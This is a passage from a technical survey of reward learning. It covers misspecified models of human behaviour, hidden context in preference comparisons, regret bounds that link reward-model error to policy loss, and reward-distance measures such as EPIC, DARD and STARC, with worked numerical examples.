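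Because requiring an exact order may be too strict, Skalse and Abate also ask whether a small error in the assumed behaviour leads to a small error in the reward. They measure the error in the reward with a distance built on the three transformations, which is 0 for rewards that order all policies alike, 1 for rewards that order them in reverse, and about 0.5 for unrelated rewards. They find that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, even an arbitrarily small error in behaviour does not guarantee a distance below 1.

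People with only a weak preference between two actions behave almost the same whichever one they prefer. With k = 1, a person who values one action 0.01 more than the other picks it 50.25% of the time. If the preference were reversed, they would pick it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred reward. Assuming that rewards are large does not help, because a reward function can assign 100 to every action and an extra 0.01 to one of them. Assuming that people have clear preferences between policies would exclude such cases, but the theorem does not cover that assumption.

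Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics have a similar effect. If the algorithm assumes a discount rate different from the person's, no error bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed, even when the two rates are arbitrarily close. The same holds if the algorithm assumes dynamics different from those the person believes in. This is a problem because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

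The three-state example shows where the discount result comes from. With a potential of −100 at s₁ instead of −10, the shaped reward is −90 for the first leg of the detour and 102 for the second. At γ = 0.9 the detour is still worth 1.8, but at γ = 0.89 it is worth 0.78, less than the direct route, so an error of 0.01 in γ reverses the choice. But few people would assign −90 and 102 to the two halves of a trip worth 1.8. The theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how often they would arise.

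### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also start with a bad case. When actions are continuous, they can take any dataset and any assumed model and construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset, and there is no reason to expect real biases to be concentrated on those actions.

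Their positive result rests on two conditions. The data must single out one reward, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c. This roughly means that an action which becomes less likely as a parameter rises never becomes more likely again as it rises further. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour) ],

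where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector and θ* the true one. On the right, the average runs over the states the person visits. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2, and a better model of the person always tightens the bound.

Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If the person discounts at γ* and the algorithm assumes γ̃, it is at most

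2|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1−γ̃)(1−γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the constant is large. With four actions, R_max = 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3. For comparison, the divergence between always taking one of four actions and choosing among them at random is only 1.4.

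In their experiments, they simulated people who underestimated chance or undervalued the future in small grid worlds, and people who misjudged the engine's power in a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. They also collected landing attempts from 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward error fell steadily as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a policy that imitated these players.

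Each of these experiments had one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A reward with one free parameter cannot express the potentials and redistributions behind the negative theorems. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a unique best-fitting reward, that nobody has established when the concavity condition holds, and that distance between parameters is a poor guide to how policies rank. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task that violates the condition. The two sets of results are compatible. Small modelling errors stay small when the possible rewards form a narrow family whose members produce visibly different behaviour, but this is not guaranteed for a large neural network that can represent almost any reward.

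Even in simple settings, an algorithm's model of a person can affect reward inference more than the person's biases do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. Inference was far worse when the algorithm always assumed Boltzmann-rationality than when it accounted for the biases. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is more than four steps away. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

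### Annotators who differ

Comparisons have a similar weakness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following or a passing mood. A single reward R̂(x,y) has to average over hidden context, and the paper proves that Bradley–Terry fitting does so by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win on average against the others.

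The proof uses the fact that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the best-fitting model's average win rate for each response equals the actual one. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted win rate, so responses that win more often receive higher rewards. In practice the pairs come from the base policy, so common responses count more as opponents.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and 20% have low incomes. One response mentions a grant for low-income students, and another leaves it out. The rewards below are invented.

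| | Mentions the grant | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| High income (80%) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Low income (20%) | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Share of comparisons won | 20% | 80% |

If all students choose the response they prefer, the fitted reward is higher by log(80/20), or about 1.4, for the response that leaves out the grant. A policy trained on this reward stops mentioning the grant, which results in a loss of 0.12 on average and 1 for each student who needed the money.

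No algorithm could fix this from the same data. If low-income students gained only 0.05 from hearing about the grant, they would make the same choices, but leaving the grant out would then have the higher average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context. Recovery is possible when the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The grant example violates this condition because the grant matters greatly to one group and hardly at all to the other.

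Numerical ratings would show how much each group cares, and least-squares fitting to them converges to the average. But people have to use the scale in the same way. Taking differences between ratings, as Lee and colleagues do in their analysis, corrects for a harsh grader who always deducts the same amount, but not for one who rates everything between 6 and 7. The average is also not always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can give too much influence to a few people with extreme preferences.

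Borda count can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose 60% of annotators give responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other 40% give them 0, 0.3 and 0.2. A has the highest average, 0.6 against 0.18 for B, and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average win rate is 70%, and R̂ ranks it first. If C were not in the dataset, A would come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which others the developers included.

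This gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the 60% who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's win rate would drop to 40% and A would come first.

Hidden context also arises when developers merge datasets. In a set of comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic, half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, and the one trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The rate for the combined model was 25.1%, because nothing in its input indicated which standard applied. Models that output a distribution of rewards can flag such conflicts.

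### What data can test

Comparisons can bound the distance between R̂ and the reward it would converge to with unlimited data, and they can also expose some wrong models of choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. In the example with three responses, A beats C as often as it beats B, although B always beats C, so the formula cannot be right. But passing such tests is only weak evidence that a model of choice is right. The college data, for example, involve only two responses, so a single reward fits them perfectly.

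A bias that all annotators share is even harder to detect. Suppose a confident tone adds 1 to how good any answer seems, and annotators otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A confident answer will then beat an unconfident one 62% of the time when its intended reward R is 0.5 lower. These choices fit the formula exactly, with a reward of R + 1 for confident answers and R for the rest, so held-out comparisons from the same annotators won't reveal the bias.

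Learning the bias along with the reward still requires assumptions. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. Skalse and Abate cite a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm which prefers the simplest joint explanation of behaviour cannot reliably separate what people want from the mistakes they make. To bound the remaining gap between R̂ and R, developers need either an assumption about those mistakes or evidence beyond people's choices, such as an independent check of which answers are correct.

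## How reward errors turn into policy loss

A bound on the gap between R̂ and R matters only if it also limits the regret of a policy trained on R̂. A short derivation gives a regret bound that depends on where the reward errors occur as well as how large they are.

### The central inequality

Let π* be the best policy under R, and let π̂ be the best policy under R̂. The regret of π̂ is J(π*,R) − J(π̂,R). Adding and subtracting the learned return of each policy splits this into three differences:

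regret(π̂) = [J(π*,R) − J(π*,R̂)] + [J(π*,R̂) − J(π̂,R̂)] + [J(π̂,R̂) − J(π̂,R)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂, so removing it cannot make the right-hand side smaller. Each remaining bracket compares R with R̂ on a single policy. It therefore equals the average error over the states and actions which that policy visits:

regret(π̂) ≤ E_μπ*[R − R̂] + E_μπ̂[R̂ − R].

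The average over the visits of π* is the undervaluation term, which measures how much R̂ underrates the best behaviour. The average over the visits of π̂ is the overvaluation term, which measures how much R̂ overrates the behaviour chosen by optimising it. If training stops early, at a return under R̂ that is ξ below the maximum, the bound grows by ξ.

Random errors affect the two terms differently. π* does not depend on R̂, so errors there are as likely to be positive as negative. But π̂ is chosen for its high score under R̂, and a score is often high because the error is positive, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 responses worth 0.5 and one worth 0.6, and R̂ adds independent normal noise to each with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.82, and the better response will almost never have it. Although R̂ is right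 on average, it overrates the chosen response by about 0.32, and the regret is about 0.1.

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, but this constant does not affect the bound. If R̂ is 5 too high for every response to a prompt, the undervaluation term falls by 5 and the overvaluation term rises by 5. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) removes the constant by measuring each reward relative to that of a response drawn from the base policy. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of π*, and then limits how far π̂ falls short of that policy.

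### Three bounds on the two terms

The simplest bound assumes that R̂ is within ε of R for every state and action. Each term is then at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. This bound can't be tightened. If response A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.41, errors of 0.1 can give them scores of 0.5 and 0.51. The policy then picks B, and the regret is 0.19, close to the bound of 0.2.

For the unnormalised return, the weights on the time steps add up to 1/(1−γ), so the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same argument to bound the effect of randomly perturbing the reward.

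A uniform bound is hard to justify for a learned reward because it covers states and actions without data. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still relies on one. Its method trains policies on fixed datasets, including a medical one, and penalises actions that lead to unfamiliar states. The environment model may become less accurate away from the data, but the paper assumes that a single constant bounds the reward error everywhere. The guarantee worsens in proportion to that constant. *RLAF* (2025), on learning from an automaton's feedback, instead assumes that R̂ is accurate on the trajectories that π̂ and the best policy follow. The central inequality requires only this accuracy, which is hard to establish before π̂ exists.

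The other two bounds start from the error on the data. Let D be the distribution of states and actions in the data, and let w(s,a) = μ_π(s,a)/D(s,a) be the density ratio, which measures how much more often policy π visits a state and action than the data do. Any average over the policy's visits is a weighted average over the data:

E_μπ[ |R̂ − R| ] = E_D[ w·|R̂ − R| ].

Replacing w with its largest value gives

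E_μπ[ |R̂ − R| ] ≤ (largest density ratio) × (average absolute error on D).

Alternatively, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its factors. The mean square of w over the data equals the mean of w over the policy's own visits, which is 1 + χ²(μ_π‖D). Therefore

E_μπ[ |R̂ − R| ] ≤ √(1 + χ²(μ_π‖D)) × (root-mean-square error on D).

Applying either inequality to π* and π̂ separately and adding the results gives a bound on regret. Both factors measure coverage and equal 1 when the policy's distribution matches that of the data.

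The root-mean-square bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* considers every method that picks a response using samples from the base policy and their scores under R̂. For any such method and any coverage value C of at least 16, there is a problem where some policy has 1 + χ² of at most C and outperforms the method by at least √C/4 times the root-mean-square error. These methods therefore cannot avoid some loss from undervaluing good but rare behaviour, whereas pessimism can remove the overvaluation term.

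### What a held-out test measures

A held-out test gives only indirect information about the error on D, because it counts wrong rankings or scores predicted probabilities, while the bounds depend on the size of the reward error. Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that developers usually cannot observe the squared error from preference labels.

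The coverage factors depend on the optimised policy, which does not yet exist when the developer tests R̂. Without a constraint, optimisation puts all the policy's probability on the highest-scoring response. If that response has probability p under the data distribution, the largest density ratio is 1/p and √(1+χ²) is 1/√p. These factors can be arbitrarily large because p can be arbitrarily small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5 given the tokens before it, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the density ratio is about 10³⁰ and its square root about 10¹⁵. Similarly, an agent that takes an action with probability 0.1 under the base policy at each of ten steps follows a path that the base policy follows once in ten billion attempts. If the chosen behaviour has zero probability under the data distribution, both factors are infinite.

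Regret can never exceed the range of R, so a bound of 10¹⁵ means only that the test result alone cannot rule out a catastrophe. Huang and colleagues explain that a guarantee for plain maximisation of R̂ has to assume good coverage of every policy the optimiser might choose, since nobody knows in advance which one will score highest under R̂.

### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and the base policy gives each with equal probability. The true reward is 0.5 for 900 of the responses, 0.9 for 99 and 0 for the remaining one. The learned reward model R̂ scores that last response as 1 and every other response correctly.

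By ordinary standards this is an excellent reward model. Its average error is 0.001. Among the 90,099 pairs of responses with different intended rewards, R̂ misranks only the 999 that include the worthless response, so its accuracy is about 98.9%. But the policy that maximises R̂ always picks the worthless response. Its regret is 0.9, and it does much worse than the base policy, which earns 0.54 on average. (A KL penalty can prevent this outcome if β is large enough.)

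In the central inequality, the undervaluation term is zero, because R̂ scores the best responses correctly. The overvaluation term is 1. The regret is 0.1 smaller than their sum because the derivation dropped the middle bracket, which equals 0.9 − 1 here. All three bounds on the overvaluation term give exactly 1:

| Bound | Error on the data | Factor for π̂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 |
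| Average error and largest density ratio | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square error and √(1+χ²) | 0.0316 | 31.6 | 1 |

The bounds agree because R̂ is wrong only about the response that the policy chose. If R̂ were instead wrong by 0.001 on every response, the average error would still be 0.001, but the regret would be zero because errors that small cannot close a gap of 0.4. For a policy that always gives one response, the uniform bound on the overvaluation term would be 0.001, the root-mean-square bound 0.0316 and the density-ratio bound still 1. The average error does not distinguish one large error from a thousand small ones, but the root-mean-square error partly does, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

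The direction of the error also matters. Overvaluing a single bad response can be enough to ruin the policy, but undervaluation causes a loss only if it affects all the best options. Suppose R̂ scores the worthless response correctly but gives one of the 99 good responses a score of 0. The average error is 0.0009 and the accuracy about 99.0%, almost the same as before, but the regret is zero because the policy can pick any of the other 98 good responses.

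### When more comparisons do not help

In the example above, R̂ was wrong by assumption. Zhu and colleagues show that ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting can cause the same failure, even when people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward is linear. Their Theorem 3.9 gives a four-action problem in which the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every M above 1.

Each action has three features, and the intended weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

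| Action | Features | Intended reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | M − 1 |
| a₂ | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | M |
| a₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₄ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The best action, a₄, never appears in the data. Its absence would not matter if the weights were accurate, because a₄ differs from a₃ only in the second feature, and the M − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ reveal that feature's weight. The problem is the weight of the first feature, which a₁ and a₂ have and the other two actions lack, because only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about it.

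In that comparison, a₂ is worse by 1 but still wins with a probability of 27%. If a₂ wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes the first weight positive, so R̂ ranks a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃. The greedy policy then picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. The proof multiplies 0.26, a lower bound on the chance that a₂ wins, by a probability of one half that the other comparisons turn out typically, which gives 0.13. As printed, the step that gives the one half covers only M above 500, but it is hardly needed, because a positive first weight puts a₁ above a₄ whatever the second weight is. When M is large, the expected regret is about 0.27.

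This example is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' Lemma 3.1, which measures error in a norm that gives little weight to features in which the compared actions rarely differ. Here the norm multiplies the squared error in the first weight by 1/M. With weight vectors of length at most 2, as in the proof, the estimate of the first weight is about 1.36, an error of about 2.4. At M = 10,000 this adds only about 0.024 to the root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. Increasing M therefore reduces the measured error without improving the policy.

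The theorem depends on a sampling plan that changes with M, because only one comparison links the two pairs of actions however large M is. If 1% of comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, there would be about 100 of them at M = 10,000, and a₂ would almost never win most of them, so more data of the same kind would solve the problem. The theorem therefore applies to behaviour that still appears in very few comparisons as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues also prove that with a pessimistic estimate, the loss in this problem shrinks at a rate of 1/√M.

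Huang and colleagues give a similar example in which all the pairs come from the base policy. The base policy gives response A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2M) each, and D otherwise. The developer knows that A is worth 0.5, that D is worth 0, and that one of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0. With M pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears, in which case both candidate rewards fit the data equally well. If the learned reward is the wrong one, the greedy policy always gives a response worth 0.

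No method could reliably find the best response from such data. But A has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the base policy's output, so the policy of always giving A has a coverage value of only 2. Huang and colleagues treat falling 0.5 short of this policy as the failure of greedy optimisation, because that loss is avoidable.

### Sampling, clipping and reward shift

The inequalities above use exact averages, but in practice developers estimate training scores from a finite number of prompts and responses. These scores usually include a KL penalty, which is also estimated from samples. Tang and colleagues bound the total error for this case.

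In their setting, the training score is an average over m prompts with k responses each. Each response contributes its learned reward minus β times the log-ratio ℓ = log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). Because a few responses can have extreme log-ratios, developers often clip ℓ, replacing any value outside the range from −τ to τ with the nearer limit. The target is the same objective with the intended reward, no clipping and unlimited samples. Tang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score and the target differ by no more than the sum of three terms:

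| Source of error | Bound |
|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) · ( √(log(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2mk)) ) |
| Reward shift | √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error of R̂ on its training distribution) |
| Clipping | β · (average amount that clipping removes from ℓ) |

The reward-shift term is the root-mean-square bound from earlier, with χ² measured between the prompts and responses of the trained policy and those used to train R̂. The sampling and clipping terms concern how well the developer can measure the policy's score. Suppose every prompt has a set of responses like the thousand above, and a policy always gives the worthless one. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.06. The log-ratio is log 1,000, or 6.9, so clipping it at 5 removes 1.9, which multiplied by β gives a clipping term of 0.19. The reward-shift term is 1. Using a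 hundred times as many prompts would cut the sampling term to 0.006 but would not change the other two.

A small clipping threshold τ limits the influence of extreme samples, but it also caps the penalty for the largest departures from the base policy. Tang and colleagues recommend a threshold that becomes less strict as the sample grows. For a sample of this size, their rule would clip about the largest 6% of log-ratios if these varied smoothly between responses. In this example the log-ratios are all equal, so the rule would set τ to 6.9 and clip nothing.

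The theorem assumes that R and R̂ both lie between 0 and 1 and that the prompts and responses are independent samples. The chi-squared divergence must be finite, so the policy cannot give any response that the reward model's training distribution excludes. The squared error of R̂ must be bounded, and the average size of the log-ratio must be finite. The developer must also fix the policy before drawing the evaluation prompts. A second theorem covers policies that the developer chooses after seeing the results, but its sampling term is larger. Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the logarithm under each square root.

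A change in prompts can raise the reward-shift term even if the policy stays the same. Tang and colleagues show that √(1+χ²) is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. If coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 25% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is 2.6.

This bound covers one policy at a time, so it corresponds to the overvaluation term and does not directly limit regret. A regret bound would also need the undervaluation term. The bound also uses the error in the rewards themselves. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and that constant does not cancel in this error, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still have a large reward-shift term.

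### Errors that training may not reach

The worst-case bounds hold even if the optimiser finds the most damaging error in R̂, but actual training may never find it. In policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on a reward, a response's effect on each update is proportional to its current probability. Rare responses therefore have little effect at first, whatever their scores.

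Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, make this precise for a simplified policy with fixed features, a single prompt and exact gradients. They compare a policy trained on R with one trained on R̂, where the two rewards differ only on a set of responses that are unlikely at the start. After training for a time T, the total variation distance between the policies (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities) is at most η if the initial probability of that set is no more than

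2η / ( Δ·exp(10B²T) ),

where Δ is the largest error in the set and B is the length of the longest feature vector. With B = 1, each additional unit of training time divides the allowed probability by about 22,000. The result explains why brief training can be safe with a reward model that would mislead a perfect optimiser, but it gives no protection against long training.

Shang and colleagues also find that some reward errors speed up learning. Even when it trains on R itself, policy gradient can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre response that was initially more likely than the best one. A reward model that scores the mediocre response too low steers the policy away from it. In the central inequality, this error adds nothing to the undervaluation or overvaluation term if neither π* nor π̂ gives that response, and it can reduce ξ, the shortfall from incomplete training.

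## Distances between reward functions that bound regret

The bounds so far measure the error of R̂ at each state and action, so they count some harmless differences as errors. Researchers have looked for a distance between R and R̂ that ignores these differences but still bounds regret. The L2 (Euclidean) distance does neither, since R and 100R are far apart while a tiny reward and its negative are close together. It also assigns a nonzero distance to the original and shaped rewards of the three-state example, which are interchangeable at γ = 0.9.

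The distances below convert each reward function to a standard form that removes such changes, and then compare the standard forms.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare reward functions without training a policy. It starts by removing potential shaping from each reward:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ].

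S and S′ are states drawn independently from one chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. Shaping R with a potential Φ whose average over states is m changes each term as follows, and the changes add up to zero.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γ·E[R(s′,A,S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s,A,S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γ·E[R(S,A,S′)] | γm − γ²m |

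EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over transitions from a coverage distribution D, and converts it into the Pearson distance,

D_EPIC = √( (1 − ρ)/2 ).

Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so R and 100R have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and a reward and its negative have a distance of 1.

The formula does not use the dynamics, so the two rewards can belong to any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. The rewards have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves as intended. If it sometimes slips, a detour away from the cliff is worthwhile under one reward but not the other. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although a policy trained on the grid without slipping would not reveal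 any difference.

With π* and π̂ again the best policies under R and R̂, and G the return without the factor (1−γ), Gleave and colleagues prove that

G(π*,R) − G(π̂,R) ≤ 16·K·‖R‖₂·D_EPIC(R,R̂) / (1−γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the intended reward. K is a density ratio, meaning that at every time step neither π* nor π̂ may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in D. If D is uniform, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 400 for 10 states and 4 actions.

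Using the normalised return J removes the division by 1−γ, but the bound is still loose. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ‖R‖₂ is 1. With K = 400 and an EPIC distance of 0.01, the bound is 64, although the regret cannot exceed 2. Even with K at its minimum of 1, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires a distance of about 0.006, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99992.

### The maze experiments

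EPIC did much better in practice than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where a point has to travel around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by regression on the true reward, from comparisons, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. They trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances in the table come from the original maze, with D taken from a policy that acts at random. Returns closer to zero are better.

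| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separated the good rewards from the bad among the four learned rewards in both mazes. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the fault in the rewards. The rewards were adequate along the paths those policies took, but a policy trained on them from scratch did poorly.

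Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward by hand to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the true goal. A random policy rarely reaches the false goal, and an expert has no reason to go there. The distance was therefore only 0.017 with random coverage and 0.00005 with expert coverage, although the trained policies failed completely. It rose to 0.40 when D came from a policy that switched between expert and random actions. The theorem accounts for such cases through K, which is enormous if D almost never includes the transitions that π̂ makes.

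EPIC is also fast to compute. On a simpler task, 25 comparisons with a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

### DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward on transitions between any two states, including transitions that can't happen. For a household robot, these include a jump from one room to another. A hand-written reward may give such a jump a sensible value, but a learned reward was never trained on one and may give it any value.

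Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, use a model of the environment to avoid most of these queries. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces the standard form with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″) ],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s after action A, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and the Pearson distance is the same as before.

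In one task, an agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls. A reward fitted by regression had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, almost as large as that of an unrelated reward, but a DARD distance of 0.028. The policy trained on the fitted reward earned 12.0, compared with 9.6 for the policy trained on the true reward.

In another task, Reacher, a simulated robot arm moves to a target. A reward learned from comparisons led to a return of 33, and one learned by regression led to 82. EPIC wrongly placed the comparison reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the comparison reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, but this gap is small given the large difference in return. In the task with the balls, a reward at a DARD distance of 0.11 produced a good policy. DARD distances can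 therefore help to rank rewards within a task, but the same distance can correspond to a good policy in one task and a poor policy in another.

Unlike EPIC, DARD does not protect against a change in the dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. They did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

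Both methods also need a broad sample of transitions. On a ten-by-ten grid where an agent can only step to a neighbouring square, fewer than 400 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of squares are possible transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested how missing transitions affect EPIC's estimates by shaping a constant reward at random 1,000 times in a small example. The standard form should be the same every time, and it was when all transitions were available. The standard deviation of one entry rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and to 7.36 with 77% missing. They propose a distance with extra correction terms that depend less on unsampled transitions, and prove an upper bound on regret for it.

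### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. Skalse and Abate used such a distance in the results on wrong models of behaviour. STARC's standard form removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. The simplest version starts from a fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and computes

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[ R(s,a,S′) − V_π(s) + γV_π(S′) ].

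V_π(s) is the expected discounted return from state s when the agent follows π. Averaging over the states S′ that can follow action a removes S′-redistribution. Shaping changes V_π(s) by −Φ(s), which cancels the potentials added to R. The result is the advantage of action a, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

In the three-state example, let π choose each route half the time, with γ = 0.9. Then V_π(s₀) is 1.4 under both rewards, and the standard forms agree:

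| Move | Original reward | Standard form | Shaped reward | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₂ | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0.4 | −9 | 0.4 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The next step divides each standard form by its size, so that positive scaling has no effect. The size can be the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the difference between the highest and lowest returns any policy can get. A standard form of all zeros stays as it is. The last step measures the distance between the two results, again with a choice of norm.

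Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance in the family has two properties, which they call soundness and completeness.

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever π₂ has at least as high a return under R̂ as π₁,

J(π₁,R) − J(π₂,R) ≤ U · ( max J(π,R) − min J(π,R) ) · d(R,R̂).

If a distance is sound and its value is small enough, no change of policy that increases expected return under R̂ can lose a large share of the attainable true reward. This holds whether training stops early or reaches the optimum.

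A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every R and R̂, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition on R̂ but loses at least

L · ( max J(π,R) − min J(π,R) ) · d(R,R̂).

Completeness guarantees that when the distance is large, some change favoured by R̂ would do serious harm. It also requires the distance to be zero between any two rewards under which all policies are equally good.

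Any two distances d₁ and d₂ with both properties are equivalent up to constants, meaning that there are positive numbers ℓ and u such that ℓ·d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ u·d₁ for every pair of rewards. No other distance with both properties can therefore improve on STARC by more than a constant factor. The constants depend on the environment and the chosen norms, and the theorem does not guarantee that U is small. Geometrically, a reward function defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constants, to the angle between the directions of the two rewards.

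### The dispute over EPIC

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, but they also extend its regret bound from optimal policies to any two policies. These results are compatible because EPIC's bound on the loss is proportional to ‖R‖₂, while soundness requires a bound proportional to the attainable range, max J − min J. ‖R‖₂ can be large even if all policies earn almost the same return.

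The three-state example shows the difference if the direct route is worth 1.79 under R and 1.81 under R̂, while the detour is worth 1.8 under both. A policy trained on R̂ takes the direct route and loses 0.01 under R. This is tiny compared with the rewards, but it is the most any policy could lose, since there are only two routes. If every other move earns nothing and D weights all nine moves between the three states equally, the EPIC distance is about 0.004, while the STARC distance with L2 norms is 2, the maximum. As the two routes get closer in value, the EPIC distance approaches zero but the policy still loses 100% of the range, so no constant U could work for EPIC.

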